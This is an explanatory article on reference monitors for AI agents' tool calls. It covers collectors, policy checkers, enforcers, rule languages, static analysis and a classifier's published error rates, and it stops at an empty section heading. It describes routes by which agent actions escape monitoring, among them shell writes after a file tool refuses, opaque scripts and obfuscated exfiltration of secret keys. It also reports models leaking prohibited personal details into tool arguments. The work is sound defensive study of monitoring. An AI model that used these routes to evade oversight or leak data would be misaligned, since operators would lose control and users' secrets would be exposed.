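# What reference monitors can and cannot see of AI agents' tool use

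## Reference monitors, agents and traces

A reference monitor is a trusted component of a computer system that checks every operation of an untrusted program before the operation takes effect. The idea comes from military computing in the early 1970s, and operating system designers adopted it. Researchers have recently applied it to AI agents. An agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop and that acts through tools, for example by reading files, running commands or sending requests over a network. An agent's operator usually wants to prevent some of these actions regardless of what text the model produces, and an obvious approach is to put a monitor between the model and the machine.

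A monitor for agents often works from a record of tool calls, the structured requests through which the model acts. But a single tool call can start a script that opens files and network connections without any further tool calls. The monitor's guarantees therefore depend on how much of the script's activity it observes.

### Anderson's reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the concept of a reference monitor for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, the usual defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine. That does nothing against what Anderson's panel called the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who can write and run arbitrary programs. A defence against such a user has to operate where programs execute and limit each program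 to the references (to data, devices and other programs) that an outside authority has granted its user.

The grants form a table with a row for each subject, meaning a user or a program, and a column for each object, such as a file or a device. Each cell lists the kinds of access the subject has to the object, such as read or write. Anderson took this table, the access matrix, from a paper that Graham and Denning published the same year. He used "reference monitor" for the notion that the system compares every reference with the table, and "reference validation mechanism" for the hardware and software that do the comparing. Recent papers on agents mostly use "reference monitor" for both.

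Anderson put three requirements on the mechanism:

- It must be tamperproof. If a program can alter the mechanism, the protection is gone.
- It must be always invoked, so that no reference has a path around it. Security engineers also call this complete mediation.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly or that it is in fact always invoked.

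Anderson required the mechanism to be small so that people could examine all of it, since only a full examination gives grounds for saying that no path around it exists. The alternative at the time was the "tiger team", a group of experts who looked for flaws by trying to break into a system. Anderson knew of no tiger team that had yet failed, but he concluded that if one did, the system's security would still be unknown, because the team might have missed the remaining flaws.

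His example of failure was the Honeywell HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But a program that needed input or output had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the supervisor is counted as part of the mechanism, then the mechanism and its supporting software ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several break-in exercises had already shown that it could not protect itself. Supervision of an agent can fail in the same way if the agent hands its work to another program that is not supervised.

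Anderson concluded that any programs exempt from the check belong to the security apparatus, so they too must be tamperproof and small. Engineers now call this apparatus the trusted computing base. It comprises every component whose failure would break the guarantee. "Trusted" means only that the guarantee relies on these components, and whether they deserve that reliance becomes harder to establish as their number grows. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026), which is about saving, copying and rejoining agents' runs, defines a trusted computing base that consists of the policy authority, the runtime that executes the agent's calls, the registries of tools and actions, the authorization log, a proof verifier and the mechanism that commits changes. It treats everything the agent writes, including the arguments of its tool calls, as controlled by the adversary.

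Even a perfect monitor covers only part of security. Anderson's concept assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that someone guards the building and the communication lines, and that the hardware works. His *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) describes the mechanism as a device for containing programs while they run, with other elements around it that establish who may do what. If the table of grants is wrong, the monitor will still enforce it.

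### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, makes it an agent. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes tools, memory, permission boundaries and the execution loop in the harness. It distinguishes this infrastructure from the model's own abilities and from the programs the agent creates and runs as it works.

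The division of labour between model and harness is strict. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company's documentation for developers, puts it flatly: the model never runs anything on its own. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the task, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools, each with the form its arguments must take.
2. The model returns either a final answer or one or more tool calls. A tool call consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments.
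3. The harness carries out the call: it queries the database, writes the file, runs the command.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces an answer without a tool call.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, shows what a call looks like in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. In his example, the model requests the "shell" tool, with the command "cat README.md" (which prints that file's contents) and a working directory as arguments. The harness runs the command and appends a second entry with the same identification number and the command's output. A single user request may produce hundreds of these pairs.

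The shell tool takes a command line as its argument, and a command line can start any program on the machine. Developers therefore often run these commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files they can write and whether they can reach the network. A sandbox may not cover all of an agent's tools. The one Bolin describes applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools from MCP servers, which are separate programs that supply an agent with extra tools, run outside it and have to enforce their own limits.

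Tools also differ in where they run. Most run on the developer's side, under the harness, but Anthropic runs some itself, including web search and code execution. For these, the developer's software usually receives the request and its result together, after the operation has finished, so it can record the call but not stop it.

The designer has to treat the agent as the malicious user, in Anderson's terms, because even a well-behaved model may read a web page or an e-mail in which an attacker has planted instructions. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorization rules for agents, assumes that the attacker's text can influence which operations the agent proposes, with which arguments and in which order. Under this assumption, the monitor must block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

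Placing that monitor in the harness would put it in the path of every tool call, but Anderson's second requirement concerns every operation, which is not the same thing. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor at the boundary of an isolated environment, objects that a monitor at the point where the harness dispatches tools covers only the actions that the agent declares. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that three command-line agents check file paths in one tool but not in another, so when the file tool refuses to write a file, the agent can still write it through the shell. The file tool's own check may still be flawless. As the paper points out, Anderson's requirements test a mechanism and not a whole system.

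Designers who call their system a reference monitor do not always claim that it has all three properties. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a monitor that checks every tool call and makes its decisions without a language model. The paper concedes that the monitor is only partly tamperproof and that its verifiable part is a text matcher that an adversary can evade. This is a fair way to report such a system, and readers of less candid papers could ask how tamperproof the monitor is and whether an adversary can evade the part that is verifiable.

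### Collecting, checking and enforcing

A working monitor does three jobs, and much writing about agents runs them together.

The collector produces a trace, which is its time-ordered record of events in one run. In a trace of tool calls, an entry might hold the tool's name, arguments and result, as in *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents follow prescribed procedures.

The policy checker reads a trace and returns a verdict, allow or deny, under a stated policy. It can run separately from the agent. *AgentLTL* can evaluate a finished trace without rerunning anything, and because the trace no longer changes, it always gets the same verdict. However, the checker's only information about the run comes from the trace, so it cannot recover events missing from it.

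The enforcer holds the operation until the verdict arrives, then lets it proceed or stops it. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a monitor for coding agents, invokes Anderson's concept to distinguish itself from tools that observe events and react afterwards. An alarm raised after an upload can still be useful, but it cannot stop the data from leaving.

One program can do all three jobs, as one mechanism does in Anderson's design, but it helps to distinguish them because they fail in different ways. A collector fails when it doesn't record something that happens. An enforcer fails when it acts too late, or when the agent can achieve the same effect by another route. A checker can fail because of its rules or because of how it is built. *Agenra* guards against faulty checking with a core whose functions have mathematical proofs, but acknowledges that the monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote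 into the policy. It also describes a monitor that correctly follows its rule and looks up the recipient, but gets the wrong address because the directory has been compromised.

*AgentBouncer* uses a language model to check requests that its prepared profile does not cover. *Ring-0 by Default* objects to all such designs because the checker's input includes the text of the action it is judging, so a planted instruction may reach the checker as well as the agent. A large language model also seems too large to verify in Anderson's sense. Such a checker may be useful in practice, but it does not provide the kind of assurance he had in mind.

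Most of the confusion is about the phrase "trusted collector". *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* points out that a trusted system must be trusted for something. A trusted collector is trusted to record whatever reaches it, without inventing entries, dropping them or changing them later. This does not imply that everything reaches it, just as a reliable camera over the front door does not record what happens at the back door.

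*Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that runs agents inside small virtual machines and signs a record of what they do, is unusually careful about what its record claims. It separates decisions, where it checked a tool call against the policy before the call, from observations. The signed record proves that the system made an observation, where the observation falls in the run, and that nobody has altered it since. Each observation is also labeled "trusted" if it is the system's own statement, such as its settings or a person's approval, or "untrusted" if the system derived it from what the agent's machine sent. When the agent opens a connection of a type that the system cannot interpret, the entry gives only the host and port, not what passed through, so it is accurate but omits most of what a reviewer would want to know.

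### The report example

These distinctions all appear in a small case called the report example. An agent works in a code repository on a machine that holds sales.csv, a table of sales figures, and keys.env, a settings file with secret access keys. The agent's task is to summarise sales.csv and upload the summary to an approved host. Under the policy, nothing from keys.env may leave the machine.

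The agent makes one shell call, which runs report.py. The script was already in the repository, so the agent did not have to write it, and no earlier tool call contains its text. It computes the summary and does the upload. Suppose that the script exists in four versions:

| Version | What report.py reads | What report.py sends | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | sales.csv | the summary | complies |
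| B | sales.csv and keys.env | the summary and the contents of keys.env | violates |
| C | sales.csv, and keys.env only to check that a setting exists | the summary | complies |
| D | sales.csv and keys.env | the summary and the key in a transformed form | violates |

The model requests the same command each time, and all four print "done". The model may well tell its user in good faith that the summary is uploaded and nothing else happened.

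Version B violates the policy even though the operator approved the host, because the approval was for sending the summary and the policy makes no exception for the keys. Version C is included because reading a secret is different from sending it. Many ordinary programs open a settings file when they start, and the policy does not forbid that. In version D the key leaves the machine, but the bytes sent do not match those in the file, so a search of the outgoing data for the key would find nothing.

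A trusted collector at the tool call writes the same accurate entry for all four versions, recording the shell tool, the command that runs report.py, and the result "done". Another collector might be able to tell the versions apart, depending on where it sits. For example, it could record system calls, the requests that the script makes to the operating system's kernel when it opens a file or a connection.

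## What a collector records when an agent calls a tool

The shell call in the report example only names a script, so its arguments reveal little about what will happen. Many tools are narrower. Suppose the agent sends the summary with an upload tool that takes a host and a text. Those two arguments describe nearly the whole operation, which is the best case for a collector at the tool call. But the call changes form several times between the model's output and the tool's result, and what the trace contains depends on which form the collector copies.

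### From proposal to result

A call begins as part of the model's response, before anything has happened outside the model, so at that point a collector can store only a proposed call. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied calls at this stage in *The Claws in Plain Sight*. They gave five models a harmless drafting task along with an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. Usually they also included a memo claiming that the task required them. The benchmark's policy prohibited sending any of the details. The model copied at least one into its call's arguments in 60 of 120 sessions, including 40 of the 90 in which the prompt stated a restriction. A local program captured the calls, and none were executed. By the paper's definition, a disclosure is executed only if the surrounding software also releases the arguments, which a monitor can still prevent.

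A collector that keeps the model's prose but drops the tool call's arguments would miss much of this leaking. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 26 of the leaking sessions, and when the researchers searched those models' responses for wording about making an exception, they found none.

The harness next parses the response into a tool name and arguments, but parsing can fail. Dong and colleagues recovered arguments from 109 of the 120 responses overall, but from only 14 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 24. They checked only the parsed arguments for leaks but divided by all sessions, so a response that failed to parse counted as a session without a leak. Haiku had the lowest leak rate of the five models, at 5 in 24, or 21%. Over the parsed responses alone, its rate would be 36%, still the lowest but much closer to the two models at 46%. A live monitor that does its own parsing may parse a malformed response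 differently from the harness, in which case the monitor approves one call and the harness runs another.

The policy checker then reads the parsed call, and the call it permits may differ from the one proposed. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a system that limits agents' privileges, replaces a blocked call with a fallback: the harness stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an error message in place of a result. A trace that holds only proposed calls will therefore list operations that never took place. If it holds only permitted calls, it will omit the blocked attempts, which may be what an investigator most wants to find.

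At dispatch, the harness hands the permitted call to the tool. If an argument is a reference, such as a file path, the file's contents may change between the check and the use. *Agenra* narrows this gap by storing each tool's result as an immutable value and giving the agent only a handle, a name for the stored value. The monitor looks up the value behind the handle, so an agent can't present a public summary for checking and then send a private report. However, the code that invokes the tool is ordinary Python that hasn't been proved correct, so *Agenra* has to assume that it runs exactly the operation and arguments that the monitor checked.

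A collector at this level records the start and end of the tool's execution. The trace includes what the tool does in between only if the tool reports it.

A harness can shorten or filter a tool's result before it reaches the model. Under Progent's default setting, the model receives an error message that the monitor wrote, so a useful trace also records where each result came from. A tool can also return an error after its action has taken effect, as when an upload reaches the host but the confirmation is lost on the way back. As a precaution, *Agenra* counts a permitted use before the tool runs and does not restore it after a failure. A task with one permitted send therefore gets one attempt, which prevents accidental double sends but means that a legitimate retry needs another grant.

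### Where the collector can sit

Developers can put a collector inside the agent framework, the library from which they build the loop. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) does this with LangChain, a widely used framework. LangChain carries out each step of the loop in one function, which AgentSpec intercepts before an action, after the action has produced an observation, and when the agent finishes. This gives the collector the parsed call, its result, the user's request and all earlier steps. It misses anything that does not pass through that function, such as a direct call from the developer's own code to a mail service.

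A proxy on the model's API sits between the harness and the company that serves the model. Every proposed call passes through it, and so do most results, because the harness sends them back to the model in its next request. The proxy does not record the execution itself, which happens elsewhere. It also misses software that acts without calling the model and any second agent that uses a different provider. It may be too late to stop tools that the provider runs itself.

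*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) puts its check at almost the same point, but inside the agent's process. One added line of code replaces functions in the client libraries that programs use to send requests to models. When a response contains a tool call, the altered library pauses the agent, sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate checking service and waits for a decision. The method works with 14 frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go and requires no other changes to existing agent code.

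A harness hook is a place where a finished agent product runs the operator's own code before or after a tool. Hooks suit people who use an agent but didn't write it. They can cover the product's built-in tools, such as its shell and file editor, which is an advantage over a proxy outside the product. But the harness has to trigger the hook for every tool and block the tool when the hook refuses it. The documentation of *Agenra* warns about a framework that logs the hook's error and then runs the tool anyway, so the trace contains a denial for an operation that happened.

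Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client in the agent's application gets a list of tools from the MCP servers and sends them calls in a standard form. A proxy between client and servers can record and block these calls without changes to the agent. Shi and colleagues tested this arrangement on OpenHands, a coding agent, by redirecting its model and MCP connections to Progent's proxy. They report that the proxy cannot protect tools built into the agent, because those tools never use the MCP connection. Progent's library version can protect them, but it requires a few lines of code inside the agent. An MCP proxy also doesn't record what a server does after it receives a call, such as other machines the server might contact when it runs a "publish report" tool.

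| Place | What it can record | What avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Proposed and permitted calls, results, earlier steps | Direct calls from other code, work inside a tool |
| Proxy on the model's API | Proposed calls, results that return to the model | Actions without a model request, other providers, the execution itself |
| Harness hook | Parsed calls and results of tools that trigger the hook | Tools without the hook, harness errors that ignore a refusal, work inside a tool |
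| MCP proxy | Calls to connected MCP servers and their replies | Built-in tools, servers with a direct connection, a server's onward traffic |

An operator can combine these collectors. For example, a model proxy and a harness hook together would show which calls the model proposed but the harness never ran. Adding more collectors at these four places wouldn't show what happens inside a tool, since all four are outside it.

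### Rules over names and arguments

A rule at this level tests a tool's name and the values of its arguments. In Progent's notation, a rule for the upload tool might read:

```
allow upload when { host = "reports.example.com" },
fallback return "host not approved"
```

When the agent proposes a call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid calls and then those that allow them. It applies the first rule whose conditions hold and blocks the call if none do. No language model is involved, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same decision.

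A language model drafts the policy from the user's request and may revise it as tool results arrive. This creates a risk, because an attacker may have written part of a result. Shi and colleagues handle it by comparing the sets of calls that the old and new policies allow. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no call that the old one didn't. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, checks this. Any other revision needs approval. A planted instruction may still fool the model that drafts policies, but it cannot add a permission without approval from a person or a setting.

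The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in tool results. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent still completed its ordinary tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

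Shi and colleagues obtained these figures in a setting that approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. The subset guarantee therefore contributed nothing to the headline result. On AgentDojo, the first draft of the policy cut the rate to 2.5% without any updates, and human review of that draft and each expansion brought it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so review need not take much of a person's time. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for covering only the tool-call phase and for relying on policies that people may write incorrectly. It also warns that a malicious tool result may cause an update that loosens the policy. The solver detects such updates, but this only helps if the approver rejects them.

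AgentSpec's rules have a trigger, a check and an intervention. A rule for bank transfers, for example, triggers before a transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and if so requires the user to confirm. The other interventions are to stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider. Rules can also trigger on a change of state or at the end of a task, so they cover more than single calls.

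Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and report that it intercepted over 90% of unsafe executions. Their results by category add up to 422 attempts to run code, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The rules flagged none of the 58 attempts in two categories because the agent had written harmless code; without these categories, the share is 91%. The researchers then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. In the category for side-channel vulnerabilities, the rules flagged 3 of 25 attempts.

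People had written those rules from descriptions of the risks being tested, so the result shows that the language can express such rules, but not how well they would work against new risks. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model generated from a tenth of the cases caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. The coding test contained no ordinary tasks, so it can't measure false positives. A test on simulated household robots did include safe tasks. The agent's success rate on those fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, while its completion rate on hazardous tasks fell to zero. Evaluating a rule took a few milliseconds.

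AEGIS combines policies of this kind with a search for suspicious content. Its checking service extracts all text from the arguments, however deeply nested, and compares it with 22 patterns for things like database attacks and references to password files. It lets low- and medium-risk calls through, blocks policy violations and holds high-risk calls for a person to review. Yuan and colleagues report that it stopped all 48 attacks in their own collection, wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%) and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. All six false alarms were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition. The attacks came from known techniques in the categories that the patterns target, and the researchers acknowledge that new variants may get past. AEGIS tends to miss attacks that nobody anticipated because it relies on a list of what to block, whereas Progent lists what to allow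 and so also rejects legitimate calls that were left off the list.

*Agenra* also lets rules depend on earlier calls. Its policy for sending a report permits one message, whose address must come from a designated directory lookup and whose text must come from a particular filtering tool. Each call must be permitted on two separate lists, one for the user and one for the application. A compiled core, written in the proof language Lean, checks each call and updates the call counts before the tool runs.

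Counting makes policies harder to maintain. For example, a task might have an ordered list of two permissions, the first for one deletion of B and the second for one deletion of A. If someone widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up and leaves no permission for B. The agent can now delete A twice, which the old policy forbade, but can no longer delete A and then B. *Agenra* includes a check for such changes. Of 51 policy revisions that the researchers wrote, the check certified all 21 that kept existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one.

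*Agenra*'s trials with live agents give less evidence of the verified core's value. Planted instructions got an unguarded Qwen model to send the private report in 15 of 20 runs, and a Hermes model in 1 of 20. *Agenra* reduced both to zero, but so did a simple guard that the researchers wrote by hand. Under attack, Qwen finished its task in 5 of 20 runs and Hermes in 10 of 20, with or without a guard. The attacks never succeeded against Claude models on GitHub tasks, even without a guard, so those runs show no security benefit.

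*Agenra* has to trust much more than its verified core, including the Python code that translates policies, carries messages and invokes tools; the Lean compiler and runtime; the content scanners; the human reviewers; and the declarations of what each tool does. Its trusted computing base, in Anderson's terms, is therefore not small, even though the verified part is. The proofs are still useful because they remove one source of error and the paper is explicit about the others.

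### Where this layer is strong

Rules on arguments work best when the arguments state the whole effect, such as the account number and amount of a bank transfer, or the recipient and text of a message. The monitor can then decide whether to allow the call before it runs, based on details that people care about. At a lower level, the same transfer may appear as one encrypted connection among many, which would make a rule about amounts very hard to write.

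The report example changes a lot if the agent has only two tools, one that reads a named file and one that uploads text to a named host. In version B, the trace would show that the agent read keys.env and would contain the text, including the keys. In version C, it would show the read and an upload of the summary alone. Version D is still difficult because the uploaded key no longer looks like a key, but the trace would at least show that the agent had read the file.

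A rule can also cover the right tool but leave the dangerous argument unrestricted. In one example in *Progent*, the final policy lets the agent message only the user's own account but accepts any text. That is sensible when the recipient is the user, but with an outside recipient, unrestricted text permits the kind of disclosure that Dong and colleagues produced, in which the tool, the task and the form of the call were legitimate and only the values were not.

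The proposed remedy is a reference monitor that checks each value before the tool runs. It decides whether to authorize the call based on each value's source, the value itself, the purpose of the operation, the destination and the argument field that carries the value. It can then allow a customer's occupation to go to a support service but not to a marketing service, even though the agent is allowed to use both. The monitor needs to know where each value came from, which the arguments alone do not show.

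*Agenra* reports a version of this problem in its own trials. The original policy required the outgoing text to carry the label "public" but did not say which tool had to produce it. In a replay of the captured calls, the policy admitted five with public text from the wrong source, all of which the hand-written guard rejected. Adding a rule about the text's origin fixed this, but the rule checks only the last tool that produced the text, so an attacker's text would still pass if it were first run through the approved filter.

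### Complete mediation as an assumption

Shi and colleagues justify their choice of layer by saying that all of an agent's external effects occur through tool calls. Each effect can usually be traced to some tool call, but complete mediation requires more. They define a tool as anything from a single function to an entire application, and when the tool is an application, the monitor may check only its launch. The design of Kairos, the monitor at the edge of an isolated environment, starts from this objection.

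*AEGIS* excludes calls made outside the altered client library from its threat model. *Agenra* lists complete mediation among the assumptions behind its guarantees. It also reports a case in which a tool that deletes files in batches was registered with fewer effects than it really had. The monitor followed its rules correctly and allowed a deletion that nobody had declared.

So mediation at this layer is relative to the declared tools. Whether the declared tools are all there is depends on the deployment, and the operator has to establish several things that the monitor cannot:

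- Every tool that the agent can use passes through the check, including built-in tools and those of any other agent it starts.
- The harness runs only what the monitor permitted, with the same arguments.
- Each tool does only what its declaration states.
- Code that the agent can run has no other route to files, the network or the monitor itself. *Agenra* protects its interface by keeping track of objects within one Python process, and the paper notes that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code.

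An operator can test the first two conditions by calling each tool once and comparing the trace with what happened. This would catch a forgotten tool, but not one that behaves differently on a later call. Blocking the agent's direct network access helps with the last condition, and the operating system can enforce the block even if the harness is faulty.

The condition on declarations is reasonable for a tool that sends one message to one address, but an accurate declaration for a general shell tool would have to include everything the agent's user account can do on the machine.

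## Scripts and shell commands whose work is not recorded as tool calls

The command "python3 report.py" runs whatever Python code is in report.py. The same command could therefore add two numbers or do anything else that the account running it is allowed to do, such as opening files, starting other programs or connecting to other machines. An opaque script is a program like this, which a tool call starts but whose internal steps never appear in the trace as tool calls.

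Many users give agents permission in advance to run arbitrary commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had set up rules allowing every shell command. Another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python to run with any arguments, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing every command.

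### What the record lacks

An entry for a shell call can lack three kinds of information, and a collector that supplies one may not supply the others.

The most obvious gap in the record is the script's effects, such as the files it wrote and the requests it sent. For practical purposes, file reads count as effects too, since a script has to go through the operating system to get a file's contents. In the report example, a list of opened files and contacted hosts would distinguish version A, which never opens keys.env, from the other three.

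The same list would not separate versions B, C and D, because all three open both files and contact the approved host. They differ in data flow, meaning whether the bytes sent depend on the bytes read from keys.env. A collector that also keeps the outgoing text would expose version B, which sends the keys unchanged, but version D would still look like version C. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), whose monitor *Tether* traces the system calls of agents' commands, consider it impossible in general to rebuild a program's exact data flow from those calls.

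Pure computation, such as adding, sorting or rewriting text in memory, leaves no effect. Transforming the key in version D and summing the sales figures are both pure computation. A policy about secrets doesn't need a record of such steps if it assumes that any input could reach any output, but a policy about procedure may need one. Suppose that the agent must check the totals before it uploads the summary, and report.py does the check in memory. A procedure checker such as *AgentLTL*, given only the tool calls, would have no record of the check and could wrongly report a violation.

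### How work escapes the record

The script in the report example was on disk before the run began, but an agent can also write code in one session and reuse it in another. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* suggests that agents save working code as functions for later tasks, and Fu and colleagues list such reusable skills among the programs that agents create, run and keep. The trace of the session in which the agent wrote the function contains its text, but the trace of a later session may contain only its name. Similarly, a build or test command refers to a task defined in a project file.

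When a command downloads code and runs it, the trace may record only an address or a package name. The code delivered from an address depends on what its server sends at that moment. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes an MCP server that loads its main code from an outside network each time it starts. Someone who takes over that network after the operator has approved the server can replace the code without changing the approved package.

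The shell also rewrites command lines before it runs them. In a line that copies "$SRC" to a backup folder, the shell replaces "$SRC" with a value set by an earlier command, a startup file or the machine's configuration. The trace entry contains the variable's name, so a reader needs to know the state of the shell to tell which file the command refers to. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a terminal command's meaning depends on its arguments, the current state of the environment and the effects that follow.

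A script can start other programs, which can start more. The harness gets back the first program's exit code and whatever that program prints. A child process may write its output to a file instead of printing it, and may keep running after its parent has finished.

Some work happens after the call has returned. A script can schedule a job for the night or install a hook that the version control system runs at the next commit. The trace correctly records the call as complete before the effect has occurred. A script can also pass work to a service that was already running, such as a database. The service's process then makes the change, so a collector that follows only the agent's processes misses it. Sistla and colleagues exclude such services from their fine-grained tracking, although they report that Tether can detect and block contact with them.

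### Reading the script first

A monitor could check report.py before allowing the call by using static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it. A shell analyser can split a line into separate commands and list the file names and hosts written out in them. A Python analyser can find every import and every call to a function that opens a file or a connection, then trace the arguments back to where the program sets them.

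This works well for a short, plainly written script. The analyser could establish that version A opens only sales.csv and sends only to the approved host, if it also examines the modules the script imports. It might even tell version C from version D, because the program text shows what the script does with the key after reading it, which neither the tool call nor a list of opened files shows.

Static analysis gives worse results when a program works out a file name, host or function while it runs. The analyser can then report, for example, only that the script opens some file. Python libraries may also include compiled code, which an analyser of Python source does not cover. Sistla and colleagues say that the operations of Python scripts and of shell pipelines with variable expansion are hard to predict statically.

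Better analysers can reduce these failures but cannot eliminate them. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For the property "sends keys.env", the argument is short:

1. Suppose that an analyser always answers correctly whether a script sends keys.env.
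2. Take any program P that only computes, and write a script that runs P and then sends keys.env.
3. This script sends the file if P finishes, and never sends it if P runs forever.
4. The analyser's answer would therefore reveal whether P finishes, for any P. Alan Turing had already proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of states, but far too many for an analyser to check. More importantly, the theorem rules out only an analyser that always returns yes or no and is always right. An analyser can return "possibly" when it cannot determine the answer. A monitor that also blocks these uncertain cases will miss nothing the analysis covers, but it will block harmless scripts too. An operator can also accept only scripts written in a restricted language for which the questions can always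 be decided. In practice, the value of static analysis depends on how often it returns "possibly" for an agent's ordinary scripts.

Even a correct analysis applies only to the text that the analyser read. The script may change before it runs, for example if a background job, a second agent or a folder-syncing program replaces report.py. The same is true of any file whose path appears in a call's arguments. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use, and it affects every module the script imports as well as the script itself.

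One remedy is to copy the script and its modules to a place where the agent cannot write, then check and run that copy. Another is to store a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, and have the launcher refuse to run a file that no longer matches it. *MCP-38* recommends storing hashes of approved tool definitions and pinning servers to audited versions, because MCP has no built-in way for a client to check that a tool hasn't changed since it was approved. A definition consists of the tool's name, description and arguments, so its hash can stay the same while the code behind it changes. Unchanged code can also behave differently when its input changes. For example, if report.py reads the upload host from a settings file, an edit to that file can redirect the upload.

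### A language model as the reader

Sistla and colleagues say that many commercial harnesses have a second language model review commands before they run. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran commands or changed files, and users accepted 93% of these requests, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model makes most of these decisions instead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan have started in auto mode since release 2.1.283, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

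The classifier does not review file edits inside the project folder, calls permitted by the user's own narrow rules, or calls to a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches. Auto mode does not apply user rules that would permit arbitrary code, including the interpreter rules that 43% of users had. The classifier reviews all other calls, including shell commands, web requests and calls to external tools.

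It works in two stages. A fast stage gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the fast stage flags a call, a slower stage reconsiders the same input and reasons step by step before it decides.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because its arguments could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool results because planted instructions usually arrive through them. These removals also hide where some information came from. For example, if the agent deletes a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent got the job's number from a query or made it up.

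Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what an action would do, however it is worded. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to evaluate the program. It can do this because the program's text is in the arguments of the tool call that wrote the file.

But the agent in the report example did not write report.py. Even if it reads the script first, the contents come back as a tool result, which Anthropic removes from the classifier's input. Under the published design, the classifier would get the same input for all four versions and have no basis for stopping B while allowing A. One default rule blocks code cloned from external repositories, but the classifier treats the user's working repository as trusted, and report.py is in it. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains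 uncommitted work, but the additions it describes do not include the text of scripts already on disk.

Anthropic published these error rates for the original system:

| Test set | Error | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
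| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 0.4% rate is per call, so if errors were independent, a run of 100 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one mistaken block. After a block, the run continues, and the agent gets the reason and may try another way. The system turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

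The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it, so hidden code was not the cause. The synthetic attempts included web requests with sensitive data and credentials placed in addresses, many of them obfuscated. Anthropic reports no separate rate for harmful scripts already on disk before the session, so the table is weak evidence about that case.

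The newer figures have the same limitation. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This strongly favors auto mode over tired users, but the danger was in the text of the command. Separately, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

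Results also depend heavily on the requests tested. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently stress-tested auto mode. According to a second-hand summary, BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the scenarios varied the scope and risk of the requested work, and auto mode allowed 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the agent's authority. This workload was much harder than Anthropic's, so the two miss rates are not directly comparable.

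### Tool calls made from code

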